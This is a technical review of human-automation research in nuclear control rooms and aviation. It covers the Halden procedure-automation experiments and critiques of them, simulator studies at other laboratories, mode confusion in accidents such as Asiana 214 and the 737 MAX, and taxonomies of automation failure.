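The researchers used IPAQ for practical reasons. Pausing the simulator to question the crew can disturb its work, and the eye-movement measure of awareness that Halden had tried instead took too long to score by hand. IPAQ was meant to keep the focus on important parameters with less effort. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, it was also sensitive to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another HAMMLAB experiment, on teamwork. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) posted the experiment's scales and instruments online as a supplement to the paper, which is one answer to the complaint that the only references for IPAQ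 were unpublished internal reports. But publishing a questionnaire doesn't show that it measures awareness of the plant's current state.

Another Halden measure comes closer to what Wickens and colleagues wanted. *Evaluating situation awareness in the control room* describes the Process Awareness and Situation Understanding measure, which asks crews about the status of safety functions and main plant systems. Its developers thought existing questions focused too much on trends in process parameters. A question about status has a right answer at a given moment, so it can show when a crew has lost track of the plant. Repeating the procedure experiment with this measure would help settle whether awareness really improved.

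Wickens and colleagues argue that the 2019 paper gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. The operators rated themselves as further out of the loop with more automation, as the trade-off would suggest, but the paper discounted this because their performance had not changed. The researchers replied that the ratings might reflect unfamiliar technology, a dislike of automation or the experimenters' expectations, and that the model does not predict how operators feel.

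All of those explanations are possible, but the objection still holds. The ratings are statistically the clearest results in the experiment, and they came from professionals judging their own work. IPAQ was also a questionnaire, yet it was the paper's main evidence against the model. The ratings may show that crews had to work harder to keep up, and managed to in these scenarios, but they don't show that recovery got worse.

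These results are also relevant to letting operators trigger a change in allocation by command. In the driving study that Downes describes, people overestimated how ready they were to take over. The control room operators, however, noticed that they were losing touch with the procedure even though their measured performance held up. If licensed crews can usually do this, they would be better placed than drivers to decide when to take work back.

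Wickens and colleagues objected that eight crews might be too few to reveal an effect. They rightly said that researchers who claim there is no effect need to show that they could have found one. If the highest degree of automation slowed crews by an average of 60 seconds compared with manual work, and the delay varied between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, a standard comparison of the two conditions with eight crews would miss the effect about one time in three. With a standard deviation of 120 seconds, it would miss the effect about three times in four.

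Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and maintained their sceptical conclusions. They admitted that the statistical power for response time and task performance may have been somewhat low, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70), and they calculated a power of 0.94 for the larger analysis.

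This partly answers the objection, since a large effect should have begun to show with more data. But statistical power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, so a power of 0.94 doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter in an emergency. If the same crews ran the extra scenarios, the new data also don't show how other crews would respond. Little new evidence of this kind is likely to appear soon, because Halden now tests operators individually. According to Skraaning, its full-scope experiments on levels of automation were done between 1997 and 2010.

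### The argument in 2024

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* drew fifteen published commentaries, and some of them returned to the 2002 experiment. One new objection was that after seeing one stuck valve, a crew would expect another in the remaining scenarios. The researchers replied that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews discovered the block valve and used it again, some tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the problem.

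This reply makes it less likely that every crew learned the answer. It also strengthens the objection about statistical power, because large differences in how crews approached the fault would make an effect of automation harder to detect. Each crew faced the four versions in a random order, which prevents systematic bias on average, but with only eight crews the orders may not have balanced out.

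Critics also argued that the operators had no competing tasks, and that automation does most harm when other work draws attention away from it. The researchers had the better case on this point, because the crews had to deal with a leak or an equipment failure while handling the stuck valve, and then with a reactor trip. The experiment may still have tested busy operators more than bored ones, since the crews had no long quiet period beforehand in which their attention might drift.

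A critic also took the overlap between the four conditions' confidence intervals for awareness as a reason to doubt the effect, which was a mistake. The intervals include differences between operators, while the statistical test removes those differences by comparing each operator with himself or herself. The intervals can therefore overlap even when nearly every operator scores higher with more automation.

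A more general defence of the trade-off is that automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely but not certain, so a few experiments without them don't refute it. That is reasonable, but a tendency with no stated size is hard to test and not much use to a designer, who has to choose between two degrees of procedure automation and needs to know whether recovery is likely to take five seconds or five minutes longer.

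Supporters of the trade-off also point to accidents. Gawron collected 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents in 2019, and a critic of the Halden experiment classified 58% of them as involving out-of-the-loop or situation awareness problems. Trained professionals therefore have such problems outside the laboratory, but the collection can't show that the problems become more frequent as automation increases, because it leaves out flights on which crews recovered and accidents that automation prevented.

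Some commentators recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect, whereas an ordinary test can only fail to find one. Bayesian analysis would suit this dispute, but it requires a prior assumption about how large the effect would be if it existed, and the researchers worried that such assumptions are subjective. The 2014 meta-analysis doesn't provide an estimate of that size because it combined rankings instead of effect sizes. Researchers on both sides would first have to agree on how much slower a recovery must be before it matters.

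Jamieson and Skraaning compared their result with the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were professionals, not students, and found little support for the trade-off in complex work. Only Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery. The controllers performed somewhat better without automation than with unreliable automation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Another of the four experiments had six participants, and a third had three for each level of automation. These studies are a good reason to doubt that results from students apply to licensed crews, but they are too small to show that the trade-off doesn't affect crews.

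For the same reason, the 2019 paper's advice is better supported than its strongest claims. It advises practitioners to be cautious about applying the trade-off to complex work, which seems right. But evidence from eight crews and one type of fault does not justify the claim that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### Whether levels of automation can guide a design

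Jamieson and Skraaning complain more broadly that levels of automation don't help designers much, even if the statistics are sound. They quote a 1985 review by Price, who wrote that methods of function allocation needed large amounts of data on human performance in the specific conditions of a new design. Price thought such data would probably never exist. Others have responded by proposing more detailed classifications, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will improve the predictions if the underlying concept is wrong.

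They give two examples from industry. Several airlines first had policies that ranked aircraft automation in a simple hierarchy of levels. They abandoned the ranking because pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. The revised policies let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group had discussed levels of automation at five or six meetings. When its speaker asked the audience at a 2014 workshop whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody said yes.

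A show of hands at one workshop is weak evidence. The airlines' experience is more informative because they tried the approach in operation and because their problem, like that in the 1998 scenarios, involved a combination of several separately automated systems.

Levels also leave out questions that designers of highly automated plants must answer. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or a single one that coordinates them, and whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should share the job. Two control rooms could have the same degree of automation and differ on both points. If only the reactor operator hears that automation has stopped isolating a steam generator, recovery may depend more on whether that operator tells the others than on the degree of automation.

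Jamieson and Skraaning object to solving the problem by making the levels adaptive, so that the system uses whichever level suits the situation. They say this risks producing "a descriptive theory of unique function allocation situations" instead of general predictions that designers can use. For example, a study might find that a busy reactor operator recovers best at a medium level of automation during a steam generator leak. Designers could not tell from that finding what to do for a different fault, or when the turbine operator is the busy one.

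A system with 27 configurations has 405 combinations to test across three levels of workload and five plant conditions (27 × 3 × 5), whereas the 2002 experiment compared four degrees of automation. Researchers could test only a small part of these combinations with licensed crews.

This is a good argument against expecting a general theory to specify when an adaptive system should change configuration, but it doesn't show that adaptive allocation won't work. The designers of a particular plant need evidence about the few configurations and transitions their own system will use, and they can get it by testing crews on that system. They can't replace those tests with predictions from laboratory experiments, so they still have to validate every configuration.

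Neither procedure experiment found that more automation reduced workload, which also casts doubt on one benefit designers expect from adaptive procedure systems. If the same is true of licensed crews in general, a system that takes over procedure steps when a crew is busy would do little to reduce its workload, perhaps because checking the software takes about as much effort as doing the steps. However, the small samples could have hidden a real reduction, and a single rating for a whole scenario could miss relief that lasted only a few minutes. Designers who want to use workload as a trigger for more automation should therefore first measure whether the added automation lowers it.

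## Simulator studies of automation level at other nuclear laboratories

Other laboratories have studied the level of automation with simpler simulators and mostly with students. They generally found that automation lowers workload when it replaces manual work. Their results on awareness and recovery are more mixed. The clearest support for a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails comes from a simulated chemical plant rather than a reactor.

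### A chemical plant in Idaho

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory ran two experiments to find out whether letting operators choose what to automate works better than fixing automation at an intermediate level. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) describes both experiments.

The researchers built a simplified plant that novices could learn to run. It mixed hot water with an invented chemical for two customers. Participants had to keep four tank levels, one temperature and two concentrations within range. The two products, with their changing demand, represented the electricity and heat supplied by a small reactor.

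Participants worked at four levels of automation:

- Manual: they operated every pump, valve and heater themselves.
- Intermediate: when a quantity began to drift out of range, software proposed a correction and made it if the participant agreed.
- Adaptable: they could hand any of four sections of the plant to automation and take them back.
- Automatic: automation ran the whole plant, and they stepped in if it failed.

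The adaptable level is adaptive allocation by operator command, while the other three are static.

In the first experiment, 101 psychology students spent about an hour each on the task. Situation awareness did not differ between the levels, and the intermediate and adaptable levels produced similar results. But many students lost control of the plant and never regained it, so the experiment provides little evidence about either level.

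For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each spent about ten hours on the study and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before continuing. On four later days, they worked for 20 minutes at each level. In every run, customer demand changed twice and a pump developed a fault twice. Sometimes the automation failed and the participant had to override it. At other times a pump slowly lost flow without explicit warning.

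The table shows how many seconds per minute the plant was out of range, on average.

| Level | Before a change in demand | During the change | After the change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

More automation improved routine control but made recovery worse, as expected from the trade-off. Safety shutdowns after a fault were about twice as common with automatic control (0.13 per fault) as with manual control (0.06). Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that the adaptable level would give both good routine control and good recovery. Its results were closer to those of automatic control on both, and they concluded that it did not avoid the trade-off.

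The adaptable level may still be a reasonable compromise. If changes and faults were equally common, it would have the lowest total time out of range, at 21.3 seconds per change and fault combined, compared with 22.2 for automatic, 23.6 for intermediate and 30.3 for manual. With ten changes for every fault, automatic control would do best, at 72 seconds against 106 for adaptable. But a second out of range during a fault may matter far more than one during a routine change, and the researchers only counted the first minute after each fault.

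The recovery result is uncertain because Le Blanc and colleagues give averages without significance tests, and participants differed greatly. After a fault, the best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range and the worst averaged 35. Part of the delay may also have come from an extra step, since participants using automation had to switch the pump to manual before they could adjust its flow.

The poor recovery at the adaptable level could also reflect how much participants chose to delegate, but the researchers give no figures for this. All the faults were in pumps that fed the mixing tanks, so a participant who automated the earlier sections and controlled the mixing tanks manually would have been well placed to notice them. Participants could automate a section only if they had also automated the ones before it, so they could not automate the mixing tanks while controlling the earlier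 sections manually.

The experiment doesn't show that automation reduced awareness. The researchers paused each run three times and asked participants which quantities were out of range and what had happened in the previous three minutes. On current conditions, participants averaged 6.83 out of 7 with manual control and about 6.95 at the other levels. On recent events, they averaged 5.81 out of 6 with manual control and 5.73 with automatic control. When the plant was stable, participants could correctly answer that nothing was out of range without knowing what the automation was doing.

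Workload was highest with manual control, followed by intermediate, adaptable and automatic. Participants nevertheless rated the adaptable level as the most stable and said it left them the most spare mental capacity. They rated automatic control as the most variable, possibly because they had learned to look for steady pump speeds, while the automation kept starting and stopping the pumps. Automation that keeps a plant within its limits can evidently still be hard to follow if it runs the plant differently from how its supervisors would.

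### Shutdowns and emergency procedures

*Evaluation of operators' mental workload of human–system interface automation* (Jou, Yenn and colleagues, 2009), a Taiwanese study, found that automation reduced operators' workload during a reactor shutdown but not during alarm resets. A shutdown takes longer than an alarm reset and has many more steps for automation to take over.

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures. More automation reduced workload but also reduced situation awareness. These results support two of the trade-off's predictions, but poorer awareness while the automation works doesn't show that people would have recovered more slowly if it had failed.

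Automating more of a procedure doesn't always improve performance, even when the automation works. Hall and colleagues (2023) assigned each of 27 participants to one of three types of computerized procedure on a simplified reactor simulator. The type that showed live plant data beside each step improved performance in some ways, but the type that also included controls did not bring the same benefits. With only nine people per type, this is weak evidence that displaying the right data may matter more than automating the action.

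### Approving a step or letting it proceed

The NRC's research programme, the Human Performance Test Facility, ran its two automation experiments at the University of Central Florida. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2025) describes them as Experiments 6 and 7.

In Experiment 6, 45 students with no nuclear experience responded to a simulated loss of all alternating-current power. They followed a computerized procedure with 25 steps, such as checking a valve's position, watching a gauge or operating a control. Each student worked with two levels of automation. Under operation by consent, the student had to approve or override the automation at every step. Under operation by exception, the automation went ahead unless the student overrode it within a set time. The automation was wrong on two of the checking steps. The students also had to watch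 twelve other gauges and tap any that fell below 20%.

| Measure | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time, all tasks | 8.8 s | 7.3 s |
| Time to respond to a low gauge | 12.5 s | 10.1 s |
| Feeling of time pressure (0 to 100) | 19.1 | 28.1 |
| Overall workload (0 to 100) | 22.2 | 25.4 |

The students responded faster under operation by exception but felt more time pressure. Overall workload did not differ significantly, although the workload ratings they gave during the task were significantly higher. Their heart rate and brain activity also suggested higher workload. Watkins and colleagues suggest that students had to keep track of the time left to override each action. A deadline would explain both the faster responses and the time pressure.

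Adaptive systems may add automation when a crew is busy by moving from management by consent to management by exception. This counts as a higher level of automation, but the crew then has limited time to veto an action, whereas under consent the automation waits for approval. A crew already short of time might do better if automation took over a whole task and reported the result.

Watkins and colleagues warn that faster responses could come with lower accuracy and situation awareness, but they report no awareness scores for this experiment and no accuracy scores for the procedure steps. The experiment therefore can't show which level made students more likely to catch the automation's two mistakes.

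This experiment is easy to count more than once because Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, and Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology*, report the same workload averages. The accounts differ in places. Schreck and colleagues found the faster response to low gauges significant, while Watkins and colleagues describe it as non-significant. Lin and colleagues write that each student worked alone, but Watkins and colleagues describe a crew of three in which two researchers followed a script. In either case, the students had no real colleagues who could make mistakes or notice the students' own.

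Lin and colleagues also compared these students with 71 earlier ones who had followed a paper procedure in a crew of three, without automation. Overall workload was 30.9 without automation, higher than at either level of automation. But the students with automation also reported far less speaking and listening, so their workload may have been lower simply because they had few people to talk to. A third group, 30 expert operators using conventional controls, had an overall workload of 27.9, close to that of the students without automation. This supports using students to study the workload of following written steps, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure also requires knowledge of the plant, which students lack.

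Experiment 7 used only operation by consent. Thirty-one students worked through 45 steps, including 20 in which they approved or rejected a proposed rate of power change. In each run the automation gave six wrong outputs. Students correctly handled about 94% of the checking steps and 97% of the power changes.

Watkins and colleagues do not report results separately for the steps on which the automation was wrong, but the averages imply a minimum for how many of its wrong evaluations the students caught. The automation was wrong on two of the 17 checking steps, so a student who accepted everything would have scored 88%. A score of 94% means about one error per run, so on average the students must have caught at least half of the wrong evaluations. They probably did better with power changes because the rule was simply to reject any rate above 50 megawatts per minute.

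The researchers also calculated the students' dependence on automation, which they defined as the percentage of steps on which a student followed its recommendation. For checking and power changes, however, their formula also counts the steps on which a student correctly rejected bad advice. The "dependence" figures for these tasks are therefore identical to the accuracy figures, and high values don't show that students relied too much on the automation.

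The students were weakest at monitoring. When they watched one gauge for five minutes, they responded correctly 83% of the time, and they noticed only 58% of the drops on the twelve other gauges. Yet they rated their overall workload at about 17 out of 100. Watkins and colleagues consider too little workload a possible problem in highly automated control rooms. The result also casts doubt on the assumption that when automation frees some of operators' capacity, they will use it to monitor the rest of the plant.

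### Waiting for something to go wrong

Control room shifts can last twelve hours, as Thornburg noted in a briefing on research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but most experiments last a small fraction of that. In the MIT study, *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations* (Thornburg, Peterse and Liu, 2012), 36 people aged 18 to 29 with no nuclear experience each monitored a simulated reactor during a four-hour session. They recorded readings every half hour and answered a question every 20 minutes, but otherwise had little to do until an alarm sounded after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. They then had to follow a paper procedure meant to take about 20 minutes.

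Eleven of the twelve people in the group with the earliest alarm cleared it, compared with seven of twelve in the middle group and four of twelve in the last. Later alarms left less time to respond, because the session ended after four hours. The last group had only 30 minutes, while the average time among everyone who succeeded was 51 minutes. Thornburg and colleagues acknowledge that this probably biased the result. Counting only the alarms that each group cleared within 30 minutes would have been fairer.

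The first two groups had more time, at least 90 minutes, so comparing them is more informative. But if waiting made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as eleven against seven about 15% of the time. This is therefore only weak evidence that an extra hour of waiting harms performance.

The result on distractions is more convincing because each of the three alarm times had equal numbers of people with and without distractions. Of the 18 participants who could use the internet, phones or books, eight cleared the alarm, compared with 14 of the 18 who could not. On average, participants spent 44% of their time attending to something unrelated to the task, and even those without phones or books often looked around the room instead of watching the reactor.

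In a busy scenario, operators may miss a failure because other work competes for their attention, and automation can help by taking over some of that work. After hours of inactivity, they have plenty of capacity but may not be watching the plant or remember its recent state. More automation would probably make this worse by leaving them even less to do. A workload trigger would therefore need to return work to operators during quiet periods as well as add automation during busy ones.

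Failures were also more frequent in the Idaho study, where participants faced a pump fault about every ten minutes and so had good reason to expect one. The MIT participants waited hours for a single alarm, which is closer to an ordinary shift. But the MIT study had no group with less automation, so it can't show whether manual work would have kept people more alert. An alarm also alerted participants to the problem, and a silent failure would have been a harder test of attention.

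### Why the results may disagree

The table compares these experiments with the 2002 procedure experiment at Halden.

| Experiment | Participants | Alone or in a crew | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, first | 101 students | Alone | Automation | No difference in awareness between levels |
| Idaho, second | 16 laboratory employees | Alone | A pump or its automation | More automation improved routine control but slowed recovery |
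| NRC facility, Experiment 6 | 45 students | Alone, or with two scripted colleagues | Automation gave wrong information during a plant emergency | Exception was faster than consent but increased time pressure |
| NRC facility, Experiment 7 | 31 students | With two scripted colleagues | Automation gave wrong information during a plant emergency | One level only; students missed many low gauges |
| MIT | 36 people without nuclear experience | Three in a room, each with a separate reactor | The plant | One level only; distractions reduced success |
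| Halden, 2002 | Eight licensed crews | Crews | A plant fault that also stopped the automation | No significant effect on response time or task performance |

The second Idaho experiment and the Halden experiment differ on all three points, so the slower recovery found only in Idaho cannot be attributed to any one of them. The experiments also measured performance differently. In Idaho, a few seconds out of range counted against a participant, while a Halden crew had to diagnose a stuck valve, which takes much longer and varies more in duration. A ten-second delay that would be obvious in Idaho would be easy to miss at Halden.

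Experience probably matters. In the Idaho study, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. That 7-second improvement is more than half the 10.9-second difference between manual and automatic control. If practice helps most at the highest level of automation, licensed operators might show a much smaller difference. Le Blanc and colleagues don't break down the daily results by level, so we can't tell from their report whether it does.

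The effect of working in a crew is harder to judge because none of the experiments at the other laboratories in the table used a real crew. At MIT, the researchers gave the three people in each room different alarms so that they couldn't help each other. This made the results easier to interpret, but colleagues normally do help each other.

The type of failure also changes what an experiment tests. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) lists seven ways people and automation can fail together. The Idaho faults mainly tested one of these, in which automation fails and the operator can't recover. The wrong information in the NRC experiments created a risk of another, in which the operator uses automation when it is inappropriate. At MIT, the main risk was that people would fail at a manual task. Doing well on one of these doesn't imply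 doing well on the others. The Idaho researchers used both automation failures and gradual losses of pump flow, but combined them in their results. Analysing the two separately would be an easy way to see whether the type of failure matters.

Newer work is developing better ways to define and compare levels of automation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear Technology*, based their levels on the mental steps that control room operators take to reach a decision. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) points to economic pressure for more automation as advanced reactors approach deployment. To explain the disagreement, researchers would need to change one condition at a time. Licensed crews could work through the same procedure at two levels of automation, with a valve that sticks in some runs and software that wrongly reports the valve as closed in others.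 Repeating both failures after several quiet hours would show whether the results hold for operators who have had nothing to do.

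## Mode confusion and automation that hides what it is doing

A crew may recover badly from a failure because it has stopped watching the automation, or because it is watching but misunderstands what the automation is doing. A mode is a state of an automatic system that determines how the system responds to events. For example, a steam generator's feedwater controller commonly uses only the water level at low reactor power, and combines the level with the steam and water flows at higher power. The level of automation is the same in both modes because the controller does the whole job, but it moves the valve differently. An operator who has the wrong mode in mind may mistake a normal valve movement for a fault.

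Mode confusion means acting as if automation were in one mode or configuration when it is in another. Most research on it comes from aviation, where the term has two senses. Rosenkrans (2008) quotes both in an article on airliner flight decks. In the first, the crew mistake which mode the flight guidance system is in and so give it inappropriate commands. In the second, they don't fully understand how the automation behaves in certain modes. A clearer mode display can correct a mistake about which mode is active, but not a misunderstanding of what that mode does.

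### How an operator's belief and the mode come apart

*Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State* (Silva and Hansman, 2016) uses "divergence" to mean a mismatch, large enough to affect the outcome, between what an operator assumes about a system and its actual state. The paper analyses eleven accidents that involved mode confusion. Eight involved the auto-throttle, which adjusts engine thrust. The other three involved different automatic systems and ended with the crew flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

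An operator's correct belief about a mode can become wrong in three ways. The table gives an invented example of each, using software that isolates a steam generator after one of its tubes bursts. The software has manual, consent and automatic modes.

| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The mode, but not the belief | A reactor trip returns the software from automatic to manual, and the operator misses the message | An alert that stays on until an operator acknowledges it |
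| The belief, but not the mode | The operator selects automatic, but an interlock blocks the command | A display of the mode in force and the reason for the refusal |
| Both, but differently | The operator selects automatic, but a valve signal is missing and the software changes to consent | A preview of the resulting mode before the operator confirms the command |

Each remedy deals with only one kind of mismatch. An alert that sounds at every mode change does not sound when an interlock blocks a command, because the mode has not changed. A preview can't help with a change that no operator requested. The title of Sarter and Woods's (1993) paper on mode errors, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", suggests that pilots find unrequested changes especially puzzling.

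Designers can look for some of these traps before they build anything. Computer scientists have represented an autopilot as a set of modes with rules for moving between them, and a pilot's understanding of it as a simpler set of modes and rules. Software then searches for sequences of events after which the two no longer match. This method has reproduced a known conflict between an MD-88 airliner's autopilot and its crew. But the analyst has to assume what the pilot believes, and real operators may hold mistaken beliefs that the analyst never considered.

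### Asiana flight 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013 after the pilot unintentionally switched off automatic speed control. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, so the pilot selected a mode that would normally have made it descend faster. But the target altitude was set above the aircraft in case of a missed approach, so the automation started a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that combination of modes, this switched the auto-throttle to HOLD, a mode in which it left the levers where they were and no longer controlled the speed.

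The pilot still expected the auto-throttle to maintain the approach speed of 137 knots. The speed fell to about 103 knots, the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot did not realize the mode had changed, although a display in front of both pilots showed the word HOLD. The pilot also did not understand that the automation's low-speed protection did not work in HOLD, and so might have expected the auto-throttle to add power in time even after reading the display. These are both senses of mode confusion, and a more noticeable display might have fixed only the first. A control room would have a similar problem if adjusting a feedwater valve by hand took its controller out of automatic without drawing the operator's attention.

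Asiana 214 is one of many accidents involving mode errors, in which someone selects the wrong mode or disengages the system by accident. One reviewer later judged that 38% of the aircraft accidents and incidents in Gawron's collection involved such errors.

### Acting under a configuration that has ended

In a static allocation, the division of work stays the same, but an operator can be wrong about what an automatic system is doing. In an adaptive allocation, the operator can also be wrong about whether a task is currently assigned to the crew or the automation. For example, the crew may act on an allocation that was in force ten minutes ago but has since ended.

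A crew that is mistaken about which tasks are automated may leave a task undone or duplicate it. If automation has handed back the isolation steps and the crew has missed the change, nobody closes the remaining valves. If automation has taken over auxiliary feedwater and an operator still thinks the task is manual, both may correct the same problem. For example, if the steam generator needs another 20 cubic metres of water an hour and the operator and the controller each add 20, the flow will be 20 too high, and both may then cut it back by too much.

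The expected number of these errors is the number of configuration changes multiplied by the chance that the crew misses one. If that chance were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, four changes a shift would produce one missed change every five shifts, and twenty would produce one every shift. A minimum hold time reduces the number of changes but makes each unnoticed change last longer. The chance of missing a change is also unlikely to be constant, because a workload trigger changes the configuration when operators are busy, which is when they are most likely to miss a message.

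Letting operators command the changes removes many of the surprises. In the 2025 trial with US Army aviators, voluntary handovers preserved pilots' understanding much better than forced ones. But an operator can still issue a command that the system refuses, and wrongly assume that it worked. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive systems are more effective when they follow the same rules of etiquette as human crew members. A reactor operator handing over a task would normally say so and wait for a colleague to repeat it back. An adaptive system could similarly keep doing a task until the crew acknowledges the handover, unless the automation can no longer do it.

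### Hidden automation in the Boeing 737 MAX

Crews can't keep track of an automatic system if they don't know it exists. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply after take-off. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the aircraft handle like the older models pilots already knew. MCAS pushed the nose down during manual flight when a sensor indicated a steep angle.

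In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reports that neither the flight crew manual nor the training for pilots moving to the new model mentioned MCAS. The pilots were working against an automatic system they could not see or understand.

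These accidents fit only one of the two senses of mode confusion. The Lion Air pilots had apparently never heard of the system, so they could hardly have mistaken its mode. But they had the wrong picture of how their aircraft behaved, and a mode display alone would not have corrected it.

Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots when MCAS failed, but not one to show when it activated normally. The failure light might not have helped much, because MCAS was working as designed on false information. A light that came on whenever MCAS moved the aircraft's tail surfaces would have been more useful, since the pilots could have connected the movement with its cause.

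Skraaning and colleagues distinguish "seeing-into" transparency, which reveals the workings of automation, from "seeing-through" transparency, which makes it so unobtrusive that people seem to deal with the task directly. They don't conclude that designers should always show what automation is doing. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, is unobtrusive. It brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and it saves lives even if drivers don't understand it. Boeing designed MCAS on the same principle, mistakenly assuming that the system was fail-safe.

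Hiding automation seems reasonable when operators will never have to take over from it and a false activation does little harm. Many automatic systems in a nuclear plant don't meet both conditions. Even a simple interlock can mislead operators if it blocks a command without telling them, because a pump blocked for safety reasons looks the same as a broken one.

### How a controller can hide a leak

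An ordinary controller can hide a fault even when it is working correctly and the crew knows which mode it is in. In a pressurized-water reactor, the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor circuit, shows how much water the circuit holds. Charging pumps add water, a letdown line removes it, and a controller adjusts the charging flow to keep the level constant. If water leaks from the circuit through a small crack in a steam generator tube, the controller can hide the leak by increasing the charging flow.

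In this simplified example, with invented figures, charging and letdown are both 20 cubic metres an hour before the leak, and the pumps can supply at most 30. The change in the amount of water in the circuit is:

change = charging − letdown − leak

| Leak (m³/h) | Charging (m³/h) | Change in water (m³/h) | What the level shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | Steady |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | Steady |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | Steady |
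| 13 | 30 | −3 | Falling slowly |

If the circuit can lose 6 cubic metres before the low-level alarm sounds, a leak of 5 cubic metres an hour would set off the alarm after 72 minutes with a constant charging flow, but never with the controller working. If the leak grows to 13 cubic metres an hour, the level starts to fall, but only as fast as it would with a leak of 3 and a constant charging flow. An operator who judges the leak by the level alone will underestimate it by more than three-quarters.

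Other automatic systems can hide the same leak. The charging pumps draw from a supply tank that would gradually empty, but an automatic system refills it. On the steam side, the leak adds water to the steam generator, so the controller reduces the feedwater flow by 5 cubic metres an hour. In a large plant, that is about 0.3% of the feedwater going to that steam generator, far too small a change for an operator to notice.

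Taking manual control can make the situation more confusing. If an operator switches charging to manual and sets it to the usual 20, the level will start to fall at once, so the switch appears to have caused a problem that already existed. A controller that has reached its limit of 30 may also still be labelled "automatic" although it can no longer hold the level, much as Asiana's auto-throttle was on but not controlling the speed.

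Controllers can't cancel every sign of the leak. Radiation monitors on the steam side should detect it, and operators can calculate a water balance from the flows. A display of charging flow minus letdown flow would show the loss of 5 cubic metres an hour directly, though the crew would still have to find out where the water was going.

Something similar happened on Air Transat flight 236 in 2001. The aircraft was losing fuel from its right engine over the Atlantic, and an automatic transfer of fuel from the tail tank delayed the warning of an imbalance between the wings. Both engines ran out of fuel, and the crew glided the aircraft to the Azores.

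### Classifying automation failures

Defining automation failure as a breakdown of the automation itself would leave out both MCAS and the leak. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* therefore proposed a broader taxonomy, which Skraaning presented in 2024 with a list of specific mechanisms. The table gives an example for each of the taxonomy's four categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example in a steam generator leak |
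|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation's own output is missing or wrong | The isolation software loses power halfway through |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation interacts badly with faulty equipment, other automation or conditions outside its design | The level controller compensates for the leak and hides it |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design makes automation hard to understand or direct | The software enters a hidden mode, or blocks a valve operation that the crew needs |
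| Human and organizational slips or misconceptions | People set up or understand the automation wrongly, for instance because of poor training or excessive workload | An operator enters the wrong steam generator in the software |

Mode confusion fits into more than one category of the taxonomy because hidden modes count as an interaction breakdown, while an operator's wrong understanding of the automation counts as a misconception. In the published commentaries on the taxonomy, one critic complained of this kind of overlap and asked how automation with "hidden" faults in its logic differed from automation with hidden modes. The researchers replied that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, whereas logic faults are unintentional. That distinction may help someone investigate a design, but it makes no difference to an operator who sees only that the automation has done something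 unexpected. The researchers themselves classified Asiana 214 as both a systemic failure and an interaction breakdown.

A second objection was that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. An operator's wrong mental model might come from inadequate training or from automation that is too complicated to learn, and these causes need different remedies. The researchers answered that a taxonomy is meant to sort events, not explain them, and that simple chains of cause and effect describe complex systems poorly. This defence is fair because they wanted to help experimenters choose more varied failures, but designers who want to prevent mode confusion still need to know its causes.

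In another commentary, van Paassen and colleagues (2024) proposed their own four classes of failure: basic, design-induced, coordination and systemic. According to *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, whether or not anything has failed. The hidden leak supports this view, because the controller works correctly and a better display would expose the problem. However, a designer will only think of displaying charging minus letdown after imagining a leak that the controller hides, and a list of failure mechanisms helps designers imagine such cases.

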